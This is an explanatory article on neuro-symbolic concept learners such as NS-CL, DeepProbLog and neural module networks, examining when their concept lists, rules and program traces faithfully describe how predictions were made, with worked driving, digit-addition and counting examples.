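# Neuro-symbolic concept learners and the faithfulness of their symbolic explanations

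## What is a symbolic explanation, and when is it faithful?

A neuro-symbolic concept learner is a machine-learning model that makes predictions in two steps. A neural network turns a raw input, usually an image, into named properties called *concepts*, such as "red light" or "large cube". A second component derives the prediction from those concepts using a logical formula, a program, a set of learned rules or a small network. Because the prediction is based on the concepts, the model can output a reason along with its answer, such as "stop, because there is a red light". Whether the answer is right and whether that reason describes what produced it are separate questions.

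The first component is a function f, the *concept extractor*, and the second is a function g, the *inference layer*. For an input x, the extractor computes concept values f(x), and the model predicts g(f(x)). *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) surveys models whose inference layer applies *background knowledge*, which is a set of rules that the designers write in advance. In the probabilistic version, the extractor outputs a probability for each concept, and the inference layer adds up the probabilities of all combinations of concept values that the rules allow for a given label. Developers often train these models on labels alone, because paying people to annotate every concept in every image is expensive. The network then receives each image with the correct action, but without annotations for concepts such as "red light".

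*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes a related family, concept bottleneck models, as having the same two-part structure. Their inference layer is a learned network instead of a written rule, and their developers usually do supply concept labels for training.

Symbolic explanations take three forms. The simplest is a list of concepts. For example, a bird classifier might output a species together with "black wings" and "medium-sized". A rule adds how the concepts combine, as in "the scene belongs to this class because it contains a large cube and a large cylinder". A program trace records each step and its result in order, so a reader can find the step that went wrong. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, 2026) gives the example of NLProlog, which answers by building a logical proof. Each proof step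 is written in readable symbols but depends on an opaque text-similarity score.

When g is a formula or a program, the explanation is a record of the operations the model carried out, but when g is a network, the explanation has to be an estimate of which concepts mattered. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, made this estimate with Integrated Gradients, which moves the concept values in a straight line from zero to their actual values and adds up how strongly the prediction responds to each one along the way. Such an estimate can misdescribe g in a way that a record of g's own steps cannot.

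### What a heat map leaves out

The usual explanation of an image classifier is a heat map, which colours the regions of the image that contributed most to the prediction. Stammer and colleagues argued for symbolic explanations on the grounds that a heat map cannot show which property of a region the network used. Suppose the true rule for a class is "a large cube and a large cylinder", but every large cube in the training images of that class happens to be gray. A network that has learned the colour and one that has learned the shape will both highlight the gray cube.

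Their smaller demonstration uses Color-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit has its own colour during training, but the colours are shuffled or inverted in the test images. A simple convolutional network scored 100% on the training images and 23% on the test images. It classified one zero, which had the colour of the training nines, as a nine. The heat map correctly highlighted the strokes of the zero but didn't show that the network had relied on colour. A symbolic explanation has separate entries for colour and shape, so it can show this reliance, provided the entries represent what their names suggest.

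### The driving example

A simplified driving task, which Marconato and colleagues take from the dashcam dataset BDD-OIA, shows why that proviso matters. The concepts are "green light", "red light" and "pedestrian". The background knowledge is a single rule: stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, otherwise go. The rule doesn't use "green light". If the extractor gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.2, and the two are independent, the probability of stopping is 1 − (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.92.

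Now take an extractor that has learned to switch "red light" on for red lights and pedestrians alike, and that never switches "pedestrian" on.

| On the road | Concepts in the intended model | Concepts in the faulty model | Decision of both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | none | none | go |
| red light | red light | red light | stop |
| pedestrian | pedestrian | red light | stop |
| both | red light, pedestrian | red light | stop |

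The two models agree in every row. Their decisions would be the same even on a test set with every possible combination of lights and pedestrians, and the training loss is no lower for one than for the other. Marconato and colleagues use the term *reasoning shortcut* for a solution like the faulty one, which predicts the correct labels and complies with the rule but uses the wrong concepts.

When there is a pedestrian on the road and no red light, the faulty model outputs "stop, because there is a red light". This explanation correctly describes the inference layer, where "red light" was true, "pedestrian" was false, and the rule yields "stop" from those values. Resetting "red light" to false and running g again gives "go". But the explanation is false about the road. The error is entirely in f, which runs before the inference layer.

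### Faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy

An explanation is *faithful* when it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Much later work takes this wording from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which distinguishes faithfulness from *plausibility*, the degree to which an explanation convinces people. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce convincing sentences whether or not they reflect how the model computed its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who relies on a plausible but unfaithful explanation of why a program rated a defendant likely to reoffend. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models and treats measuring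 faithfulness as still an open problem, because verdicts can vary with the task and the model.

In the driving example, the plausibility of the explanation depends on what the person judging it can see. A passenger who can see the road will find "there is a red light" absurd, but an auditor who reads the log the next day will have no reason to doubt it, because the decision is correct, the rule is valid and the reason is sensible.

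An auditor can't use label accuracy to tell the two models in the table apart, because it is the same for both. In the faulty model, the "red light" concept systematically responds to pedestrians, but the label is right each time, so training on labels doesn't correct the concept. This differs from an ordinary perception error, where an extractor that has learned what a red light looks like may still miss one in fog. The concept then keeps its meaning, but the car drives on, so the label is wrong and the mistake lowers the model's test score.

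### Three criteria in use

Researchers who measure faithfulness have used at least three criteria, and on the driving example these give different verdicts.

By one criterion, an explanation is faithful if it agrees with the model's internal computation. *NeuroFaith* (2025), a method for explanations that language models write about themselves, scores an explanation by the share of its concepts that matter to the model's internal processing. A concept can count if a probe detects it in the model's hidden states or, more strictly, if it has a causal effect on the prediction. Yang likewise asks for interventions, in which changing an intermediate value should change the output as the explanation implies. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) built an image classifier whose structure lets a user trace how much each concept contributed to the output score. They consider it restrictive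 to assume that a model's concepts match human expectations, and they don't require this for faithfulness. The red-light explanation meets the criterion of agreement with the internal computation.

Intervening on one concept at a time can miss concepts that matter to the decision. When the road has both a red light and a pedestrian and the intended model recognises both, resetting either concept alone leaves the decision at "stop". Neither concept then appears to matter, although the rule makes each sufficient for stopping.

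Jacovi and Goldberg found that many existing tests by other researchers rely on a less obvious assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, an explanation method fails if it gives different explanations for models with identical decisions. The driving example shows why this test is wrong. The two models make identical decisions, but the explanation is "pedestrian" for one and "red light" for the other, and both correctly describe what g did. Jacovi and Goldberg left open whether the assumption is valid, but it does not hold for concept learners.

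The criterion of Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, is behavioural: a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. They let a second model guess the first model's answer to a slightly different question, once without the explanation and once with it, and compute

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

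If the guesser is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, so the explanation removed a third of the errors. Across 18 language models and 7,000 pairs of questions from fields such as health and business, the models' own explanations gave gains between 11% and 37%. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five guessing models guessed wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car run into four men, explaining that it would not actively intervene, but it chose to swerve when the sexes were swapped and staying on course would kill four women.

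This test gives a mixed result on the driving example. If we remove the pedestrian from the scene, an observer who trusts the explanation expects the car to stay where it is, since the supposed cause has not changed, but the car drives off. An observer who ignored the explanation and applied the traffic rule to the visible scene would have predicted this correctly, so here the explanation makes the prediction worse. If we instead add a real red light to the original scene, both observers correctly predict "stop". The score depends on which related inputs we try, and Mayne and colleagues say that the validity of their measure depends on that choice.

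Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, judge faithfulness only by how well the extractor recovers the true concepts. In the notation used here, the extractor f is faithful if it minimises the expected mismatch E[L(f(x), c)] over the images of the actual task, where c is the true concept values and L measures the distance between prediction and truth. Such an extractor outputs the expected true value of every concept given the image. The red-light explanation lacks this property, which Espinosa Zarlenga calls "concept fidelity" and treats as the accuracy of the explanation.

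This last criterion appears to conflict with one of Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines, that a test of faithfulness should not use human-provided gold labels. They worried that such labels bring in human beliefs about what the model *should* do, and so reward plausibility. Concept labels only establish whether the printed word applies to the picture. Checking this is part of checking the explanation, because readers take "red light" in its English sense, but it does not show whether g used the concept.

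### Three conditions for taking an explanation at its word

No single score covers all of this. To accept the explanation "stop, because there is a red light", a reader has to assume three things. The model must have derived "stop" from its concept "red light" (*reasoning faithfulness*). The concept must respond to red lights in the world (*correct grounding*). Its value must not carry further information that the inference layer uses (*absence of leakage*). Predictive value in Mayne and colleagues' sense can fall when any of these assumptions is false, so a low score suggests a problem but doesn't show which assumption failed.

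The main advantage of symbolic models is reasoning faithfulness. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) describes a symbolic process trace as "faithful by construction" and contrasts it with a language model's rationale, which is reconstructed after the fact. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned that inherent interpretability is only a claim until somebody verifies it. The two positions are compatible because the guarantee depends on whether the architecture uses the rule to compute the label. Some neuro-symbolic models use the rule only during training, as a penalty called the semantic loss. At prediction time, the network outputs the concepts and the label side by side without applying the rule, so it can output "red light" and "stop" without the first having led to the second.

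Jacovi and Goldberg also expected strict faithfulness to be unattainable, reasoning that an interpretation approximates a model and so loses information. But a complete trace of a fixed formula does not approximate g, so this one condition can be met exactly.

This exactness applies only to g. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) write in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, a paper from a 2026 workshop of the French research organisation CNRS, that explanations of this kind are "faithful to the explicit symbolic computation" but do not explain why the network assigned those symbols to the input. They consider neuro-symbolic models interpretable by design only when the symbolic reasoning stays within bounded complexity and the symbols have the same meaning in the neural and symbolic parts. The faulty driving model easily meets the complexity requirement but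 violates the one on meaning.

Confirming that the grounding is correct therefore requires evidence about f from outside the trace. Heat maps are of some use here. Stammer and colleagues pass the inference layer's explanation back to the extractor and display the image regions of the objects that mattered. In the driving example, such a display for the concept "red light" should highlight a person, giving the user a reason to distrust the concept's name.

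Leakage can occur even when every concept is correct. Suppose an extractor outputs 0.90 for "red light" when the light is alone and 0.99 when a cyclist is also on the road. Both values correctly indicate "true", yet a learned inference layer can use the difference to detect the cyclist. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that an extractor they trained on the task's own images had a concept error of zero, while the full model scored 0.56 on a leakage measure where zero means no leakage. They also report extractors with concept errors between 0.32 and 0.50 and zero leakage, but they paired these with an inference layer for which the measure is zero by definition. These results therefore show that concept errors without leakage are logically possible, but not how often they occur.

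In trained models the two faults may well occur together. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, call an explanation faithful only if the model detects concepts accurately and has no leakage. In a news classifier they trained on concepts and labels at the same time, the poorly detected concepts leaked more information about the label than the others did. This evidence is somewhat weaker because their reference values for the concepts came from pretrained networks rather than people.

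Espinosa Zarlenga disputes that leakage is always a defect. If the list of concepts omits something the task requires, accurate predictions may require extra information in the concept values, and a leak-free model with the same incomplete list could not fully explain its predictions either. This argument concerns which models are worth building, but a reader who takes a leaky model's printed concepts as the whole reason for its prediction is still mistaken.

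## How does a model that runs a program explain its answer?

The driving model applies one rule to every image, but a model that answers questions about images needs a different rule for each question. It therefore translates each question into a short program and runs it on the image. Its explanation is the program trace. A reader who relies on the trace assumes that the program matches the question, that the concepts are right, and that each step does what its name suggests.

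### The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner

Mao, Gan and colleagues built a model of this kind, NS-CL, in *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (2019). They tested it mainly on CLEVR, a dataset that pairs computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders with questions such as "How many cubes are behind the sphere?"

NS-CL first uses a detection network called Mask R-CNN to draw a box around each object in the image. A second network then turns the contents of each box into a list of numbers. NS-CL adds similar numbers for the whole image, because whether an object counts as large or on the left depends on the rest of the scene.

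It then compares each object with the concepts it has learned. Every attribute, such as shape or colour, has a small network that maps the object's numbers to a point in a space for that attribute alone. Every concept, such as "cube", is a learned vector in one of these spaces, called its concept embedding. The probability that an object is a cube is

P(cube) = σ((s − γ) / τ),

where s is the cosine similarity between the object's point in the shape space and the embedding of "cube", γ and τ are constants, and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

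A separate network, the parser, translates the question into a program. The programming language has a small set of operations for selecting objects with a property (filter), finding objects in a given relation to another (relate), reading off an attribute (query), counting, comparing and testing whether anything is there. For example, "How many red cubes are there?" becomes count(filter(cube, filter(red, scene))). This example keeps the two filters separate because that is easier to follow, but NS-CL merges neighbouring filters into one step.

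Finally, an executor with no learned parts runs the program. It represents a set of objects as a list giving the probability that each object belongs to the set. Filtering takes the smaller of each object's current probability and the probability that it matches the concept. Counting adds up the probabilities in the list, and testing for existence takes the largest.

Take a scene with three objects:

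| Object | P(red) | P(cube) | Value after both filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The count is 0.90 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 1.05, so the answer is 1. If the trace lists every object with a value above 0.5, it reads "red: objects 1 and 3; of these, cubes: object 1; count: 1".

This trace is correct but incomplete. It excludes objects 2 and 3, although they contributed 0.15 to the count. This does not change the rounded answer here, but contributions from excluded objects can change it in other scenes. If one object had a value of 0.90 and nine others had 0.08 each, the sum would be 1.62, which rounds to 2, while the trace would list only one red cube. The trace also gives both "red" and "cube" as reasons for selecting object 1, but the minimum keeps only the 0.90 from "cube", so lowering the probability of "red" from 0.95 to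 0.91 would not change the count.

Developers can remove the discrepancy by rounding earlier. Mao and colleagues note that all operations can be converted to discrete ones after training. The executor then works with exactly the sets that the trace lists, and in the ten-object scene the answer changes from 2 to 1. The printed trace therefore matches the rounded execution exactly but only approximates the soft one.

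### Learning from questions and answers

NS-CL uses soft values for training. It learns from images, questions and answers, without labels for the objects' properties and without example programs. A small change in a concept probability produces a small change in the answer, so the training procedure can trace an error in the answer back through the program to the concept embeddings and the image network.

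A program cannot change by a small amount, so the parser learns by trial. It proposes a program and gets a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong program can also earn this reward, since "the red object left of the sphere" and "the red object left of the cube" may well be the same object in a particular scene. The trace of such a program correctly records what the executor did, but the program answers a different question from the one asked. Mao and colleagues relied on the variety of scenes to eliminate these programs, since each will give a wrong answer somewhere. They also weighted each successful program by the probability the parser already assigned to it, so that programs that succeed only occasionally receive smaller and smaller updates.

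The order of the training material was essential. NS-CL was trained first on questions about single objects in scenes of at most three objects, then on questions about relations, and finally on the full range of questions. When Mao and colleagues removed the gradual increase in the number of objects, the perception network stayed at about chance level. Joint training of the perception network and the parser failed to converge when they removed the gradual increase in question complexity.

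The phrase "questions and answers alone" needs some qualification. Mask R-CNN, which finds the objects, was first trained on 4,000 CLEVR images annotated with bounding boxes. The designers also supplied the programming language and the list of words that name concepts. The image network started from weights trained on the photo collection ImageNet, although accuracy fell by less than one percentage point without them.

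### What the results showed

NS-CL answered 98.9% of the CLEVR validation questions correctly after training on 5,000 images, less than a tenth of the training set. In 2019 this matched the best result of any model trained without program annotations. TbD, a network trained on 700,000 annotated programs, reached 99.1%. When Mao and colleagues trained the competing networks on a tenth of the images, TbD's accuracy fell to 54.2% and that of another network, MAC, fell to 67.3%.

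The accuracy of the intermediate results matters more for the trace. NS-CL classified object properties correctly about 99% of the time without training on property labels. When Mao and colleagues ran the parser's programs on the true scene descriptions, they gave the right answer on more than 99.9% of questions. So on CLEVR, the concept "red" picked out red objects, and the programs matched the questions. NS-CL was somewhat less accurate on spatial relations, which Mao and colleagues attributed to the lack of direct questions about them in CLEVR.

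The trace also helped to locate errors. One question asked for the colour of the big box to the left of the blue metal cylinder, and the program stopped at its first step because it found no such cylinder. The stored concept values showed that NS-CL had recognised a small blue cylinder but classified its material as rubber.

In the training scenes of CLEVR-CoGenT, a variant of CLEVR, cubes are always gray, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are always red, green, purple or cyan. Mao and colleagues found that concepts learned directly from these scenes classify shapes by colour. A trace from such a model would contain the step "filter(cube)" and lead to correct answers on the training distribution, even though the step selected objects by colour. When they trained the attribute networks beforehand and froze them, NS-CL scored 98.8% on the original colour scheme and 98.9% on the reversed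 one. Having separate spaces for colour and shape was therefore not enough by itself to stop the model from confusing the two.

On VQS, a dataset of questions about everyday photographs, NS-CL performed about as well as ordinary networks. One of the traces that Mao and colleagues show reaches the correct answer but selects a dish when the question is about a cake. They did not measure how often such errors occur, so the 99% figure for CLEVR cannot be assumed to hold for photographs.

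Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu's own retrospective, *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (2025), presents NS-CL as the starting point of a wider programme. It defines a concept as a set of parameters, a program and a neural part, and describes applications to video, three-dimensional scenes and robots. For a robot, the concept "put-left-of" has a precondition (the robot holds the object), a postcondition (the object is to the left of the other one) and a learned controller that produces the movement. The paper lists data efficiency, generalisation to new combinations, continual learning and transfer between tasks as advantages, but not faithful explanation. When a step uses a learned controller, that step is itself a neural network.

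Other researchers have changed parts of the design. Stammer and colleagues' concept learner uses a network called Slot Attention to find objects and has a neural inference layer. LEFT, a system covered in the survey *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (Sinha, Premsri and colleagues, 2025), uses a language model to write the program.

### DeepProbLog and the most probable proof

NS-CL's minimum and sum are convenient approximations, whereas *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) uses exact probabilities. It extends ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts can be uncertain, by letting a neural network supply the probabilities of some facts. The designers write the rules, while other models learn theirs from data.

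The standard example is adding two handwritten digits. The network looks at each image and gives a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. The program contains one rule: images X and Y have the sum Z if X shows a digit a, Y shows a digit b, and a + b = Z. To evaluate a possible sum, DeepProbLog first collects every instance of the rule that could produce it. It rewrites these as a logical formula over the uncertain facts and compiles the formula into a diagram. It then works through the diagram from the bottom up, multiplying at each "and" and adding at each "or". The result is the *success probability* of the query:

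P(query) = Σ P(w), over all combinations w of facts in which the query holds.

Suppose the network gives the first digit equal probabilities of being a 2 or a 3, and the second digit a 0.4 probability of being a 2 and a 0.6 probability of being a 3.

| | Second digit 3 (0.6) | Second digit 2 (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| First digit 2 (0.5) | sum 5, probability 0.30 | sum 4, probability 0.20 |
| First digit 3 (0.5) | sum 6, probability 0.30 | sum 5, probability 0.20 |

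The model answers 5 because that sum has the highest probability, at 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50, compared with 0.30 for 6 and 0.20 for 4.

A natural explanation is the most probable proof of the answer, which De Raedt and Kimmig (2013), in *Probabilistic Programming Concepts*, call the Viterbi proof. Here it is "5, because the first digit is 2 and the second is 3". This proof is valid, but it accounts for only 0.30 of the answer's 0.50 probability, or 60%. The other 40% comes from a second proof, which classifies both images differently. Without it, 5 would tie with 6.

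If the network now leans slightly towards 3 for the first digit, with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the most probable reading of the two images becomes (3, 3), with a probability of 0.306. But the answer 5 still has a probability of 0.294 + 0.204 = 0.498, so the model continues to give it. A list of the most likely value for each concept would read "3 and 3, therefore 5". The model's arithmetic is correct, and the contradiction arises entirely from printing one value per concept. The most probable proof of 5 avoids the contradiction, but it relies on a reading of the images that has a lower probability than (3, 3).

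A proof's share of the total probability is harder to interpret when proofs overlap. In De Raedt and Kimmig's example, Mary calls if an alarm goes off and she hears it, and either a burglary or an earthquake sets off the alarm. With probabilities of 0.1 for a burglary, 0.2 for an earthquake and 0.7 for Mary hearing the alarm, the probability of a call is 0.196. The best proof uses the earthquake and has a probability of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, about 71% of the total. The burglary proof has 0.07, about 36%. The shares add up to more than 100% because a burglary and an earthquake can happen together, so both proofs can hold at once. The digit proofs cannot overlap, since an image shows only one digit.

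De Raedt and Kimmig distinguish the best proof from the most probable complete state of affairs. In the alarm example, the complete state also specifies whether a neighbour, John, hears the alarm, which is irrelevant to Mary's call. *On the Implementation of the Probabilistic Logic Programming Language ProbLog* (2010) defines an explanation as a minimal set of facts that is enough to derive the query, which excludes such irrelevant facts.

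A fairly simple way to make a proof-based explanation more faithful is to print several proofs, along with the proportion of the total probability that they cover. *Lazy Explanation-Based Approximation for Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2015) explains that the probability of a single proof is a lower bound on the probability of the query, and that adding more proofs improves the bound. In the digit example, two proofs cover the total probability. For larger problems, a complete list becomes unreadable. Two three-digit numbers can add up to 999 in 1,000 ways, for example, although a confident network will give almost all of them a negligible probability.

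Another option is to have the model itself use fewer proofs. Sinha and colleagues point out that ProbLog searches exhaustively, while Scallop, a similar framework, can save time by using only the k best results. If a model adds up only k proofs, those proofs are a complete record of its computation, but its answer may change. With k = 1 and the probabilities 0.51 and 0.49, the digit model would answer 6 instead of 5.

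DeepProbLog's training signal comes from the answer, as in NS-CL. Manhaeve and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the player wins if a drawn ball is red or at least one of two coins shows heads. If the network gives the coins probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 for heads, and the ball is red with probability 0.5, the probability of winning is 1 − (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.96. A small increase in the first coin's probability of heads raises the probability of winning by 0.4 times that amount, while the same increase for the second coin raises it by only 0.05 times that amount. Training adjusts the network in these proportions and needs no labels for the coins.

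In the digit task, DeepProbLog learned from pairs of images labelled only with their sum. It scored higher than a convolutional network that predicted the sum directly, and after training on single digits it could add three-digit numbers with somewhat lower accuracy. These scores measure accuracy on the sums, but Manhaeve and colleagues inspected the concepts in a different game with coins and coloured balls. After training on 256 rounds, the two networks classified the coins and the colours correctly. Sinha and colleagues observe that most neuro-symbolic frameworks are still supervised only on the final output, and cite DomiKnowS as one that allows a separate loss for each concept.

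### Does a step do what its name says?

In NS-CL and DeepProbLog, people wrote the operations, so "count" is certain to count. *Neural module networks*, which Andreas and colleagues introduced in 2016, also translate a question into a program, but many of the steps are small neural networks, called modules. The program determines which modules run and in what order. Training determines what each module computes, usually using final answers alone, so a module isn't certain to perform the operation it is named after.

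In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) tested whether modules do the job their names describe. In one example, the network had to judge whether the sentence "All the dogs are black" was true of a picture with a black dog and one of another colour. The program finds all the dogs, picks out the black ones, counts both groups and compares the numbers. The network correctly judged the sentence to be false, but its "find dogs" module had missed one of the dogs. According to Subramanian and colleagues, "find" had taken over part of the job of "filter". The fault here lies in the inference steps themselves, whereas in the driving example the rule was applied correctly to a badly grounded concept.

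To measure this, Subramanian and colleagues had people mark the correct output of each module for 536 examples from NLVR2, in which a model judges whether a sentence describes a pair of photographs, and 215 from DROP, which has questions about text passages. They supplied the correct program so that translation errors would not affect the score. For photographs, a module outputs a probability for each box in the image. The researchers compared the boxes above 0.5 with the human markings and computed F1, which combines the share of selected boxes that are right with the share of marked boxes that the module found. A perfect module would score only 0.89 on average, because the object detector doesn't always propose a suitable box.

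| Version of the network | Accuracy of answers | F1 of module outputs |
|---|---|---|
| flexible counting module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| counting by simple addition | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| counting with a small graph module | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| graph module, isolated words | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| graph module, pre-trained steps | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| graph module, both remedies | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The most accurate version had by far the worst intermediate outputs. Its counting module could access the boxes' visual features, so it could recognise and count the objects by itself, and training put little pressure on the earlier modules to learn their tasks. In one case, the "find" module produced meaningless probabilities, but the final count of three was still correct.

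Counting by addition, as in NS-CL, rules out this possibility, because the count can be right only if the earlier modules select the right boxes. But it has the weakness seen in the ten-object scene. Subramanian and colleagues note that twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each add up to one object. The graph module, which has fewer than 300 learned parameters, reduces this problem by learning to ignore overlapping and low-probability boxes.

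Two further remedies change the modules' input and training data. The language network that encodes the question mixes information from neighbouring words into each word, so the module for "find car" in a question about a red car may receive a representation of "car" that already includes "red". In a question about llamas eating, "find llamas" selected no llamas, apparently because it was searching for llamas that were eating. Subramanian and colleagues therefore hid the rest of the sentence from each module. They also pre-trained "find" and "filter" on a different dataset, whose annotations showed which boxes were correct. Together these measures raised F1 from 0.28 to 0.47 and lowered accuracy by about one point.

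For text, the faithfulness score is a cross-entropy that measures how little probability a module gives to the words people marked, so lower is better. Supervising some of the modules that look for numbers and dates improved the score from 11.2 to 6.5 without making the answers worse. In a version without program supervision, removing a module that could extract an answer directly from the passage improved the faithfulness score from 9.5 to 6.9, but the answer score fell from 63.5 to 60.8. Subramanian and colleagues also argue that a network needs separate modules for sorting and comparing, since other modules will otherwise take over these tasks. The evidence for this is less clear, because a network without these modules scored 8.4, worse than the supervised network's 6.5 but better than the 11.2 of the network without extra supervision.

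The F1 scores reflect ordinary perception errors as well as steps that do the wrong job. "Find" scored 0.71 for dogs but 0.05 for safety pins, and some things, such as grass or water, are difficult to mark with a box. The comparison of counting modules is better evidence that work shifts between steps. Replacing the flexible module with addition raised the F1 of "find" from 0.12 to 0.31, although the underlying image network was the same.

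Subramanian and colleagues found that networks with faithful steps coped no better with new kinds of questions about photographs, and the least faithful version tended to generalise best. On text, however, module supervision raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3 when a network trained on questions about maximums and "greater than" had to answer questions about minimums and "less than".

### Later tests

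*Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which one module did another module's work. To find the longest field goal in a report of a football game, the program is meant to find all field goals and then take the maximum. The network instead selected the longest one in the "find" step, which it could do because the encoding of "field goal" contained information about the word "longest". The trace therefore showed a maximum taken over a set that contained only the longest field goal.

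Their remedy requires no labels for the intermediate results. If two questions about the same passage both need the field goals, an additional loss penalises differences between the two outputs of "find". Across all question types, this improved the faithfulness score from 46.3 to 13.0 and the answer score from 70.3 to 73.5. (The 46.3 is not comparable with Subramanian and colleagues' scores, because the selection of questions was different.)

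A smaller experiment with maximum, minimum and counting questions showed that consistent outputs can still be wrong. Gupta and colleagues paired these questions with constructed ones, such as "What were the field goals?", for which they had no answers.

| Question types with paired examples | Faithfulness score (lower is better) | Score on counting questions |
|---|---|---|
| none | 110.4 | 36.2 |
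| maximum and counting | 99.2 | 43.0 |
| maximum and minimum | 56.5 | 39.7 |
| all three | 25.9 | 58.8 |

When the pairs covered only maximum and counting questions, "find" could satisfy the new loss by selecting the longest field goal in both the original and the constructed question. Adding minimum questions ruled this out, because the same output then had to work for both the longest and the shortest field goal.

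Even supervised steps can be unreliable. *Meta Module Network for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2019) describes a network trained on a symbolic teacher's intermediate results. Its first choice of object matched the teacher's 59% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing. Only 44% of "relate" steps and 60% of "query" steps were correct.

Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018) tested traces on people in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*. They found that users understood their network's reasoning better than that of competing models, and could better predict from its intermediate outputs when it would succeed or fail. Such predictions help users decide whether to trust an answer, but they are weaker evidence about whether the steps are faithful. In Subramanian and colleagues' example, "find dogs" missed a dog and the answer was still right, though a user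 who saw the miss would reasonably have predicted a wrong answer.

Another approach is to ask the model the intermediate questions directly, without inspecting its internals. *Measuring Compositional Consistency for Video Question Answering* (2022) breaks each question into sub-questions and computes two accuracies. Compositional accuracy is the model's accuracy on questions for which it answered every sub-question correctly, and "right for the wrong reasons" is its accuracy on questions for which it got at least one sub-question wrong. If a model scores 80% on the first and 78% on the second, its answers hardly depend on the supposed intermediate steps. A third measure, internal consistency, checks whether the model's answers contradict one another. *Neural-Symbolic VideoQA* (2024) applies the same measures to a neuro-symbolic model.

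These tests work for any model, even one without a trace, but they assume that a model handles a sub-question the same way when it is part of a longer question. Gupta and colleagues' football example shows that this assumption can fail. A network may list all the field goals when asked for them but skip that step when asked for the longest one.

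## Do models that learn their own rules decide by them?

Some models learn their rules from data because nobody has a complete rule for tasks such as telling 200 bird species apart or predicting which patients will survive intensive care. They produce these rules in one of two ways. In *rule extraction*, a network computes the label from the concept values, and a separate procedure looks for a formula that gives the same labels. That formula can contradict the prediction it is supposed to explain. In *rule execution*, the model produces a rule first and evaluates it on the concept values to get the label, so the rule and the prediction can differ only through rounding.

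*Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviews 273 studies of symbolic explanation in deep learning. About 29% extracted symbolic knowledge from trained networks, 26% used such knowledge in training, and 45% combined symbolic and neural parts in one model. Research has shifted towards the combined models since 2020. Evaluation methods differ widely between studies, and the review lists measuring causal faithfulness at scale as an open problem.

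### How a network's behaviour becomes a formula

Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, designed a network that tries to use few concepts, so that a short formula can describe it. Each class has its own first layer, which takes the concept values as input. The relevance γ of a concept is the sum of the absolute weights that lead from it into this layer. A softmax function turns the relevances into shares that add up to 1:

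α_j = exp(γ_j / τ) / Σ exp(γ_l / τ), summed over all concepts l,

where the constant τ controls how far the most relevant concepts stand out. The layer divides every share by the largest one and multiplies the concept values by the results. The most relevant concept therefore enters the network at full strength, while weak ones shrink towards zero. Training minimises the classification error plus λ times the entropy of the shares, −Σ α_j log α_j. The entropy is zero when one concept has the entire share and highest when all shares are equal, so a larger λ pushes the network towards fewer concepts.

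For example, a network for the class "stop" might have relevances of 3.0 for "red light", 2.8 for "pedestrian" and 1.0 for "green light", with τ set to 1. After the division, their strengths are 1, 0.82 and 0.14. The extraction procedure keeps concepts with a strength of at least 0.5, so it drops "green light". It then runs the network on a set of images, rounds the concept values and the outputs to 0 or 1, and lists them in a truth table.

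| Red light | Pedestrian | Network's output for "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every row with an output of 1 becomes a conjunction, such as "red light and not pedestrian". Joining the three conjunctions with "or" and simplifying gives "stop if red light or pedestrian". In larger problems, the procedure ranks the conjunctions by how many images they cover and adds them one at a time as long as the formula's accuracy on validation data improves.

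The formula and the network can disagree for several reasons. Barbiero and colleagues point out that rounding gives images with the concept values (0.1, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.9) the same row. The network receives different numbers for these images, however, and may give them different labels. The formula leaves out "green light", but the network still receives it at 14% strength. Rare combinations of concepts may be missing from the table, or may cover too few images to be included in the formula. Barbiero and colleagues call the model explainable by design because it is pushed during training to use few concepts. This makes a good formula easier to find, but the network still computes every label without using the formula.

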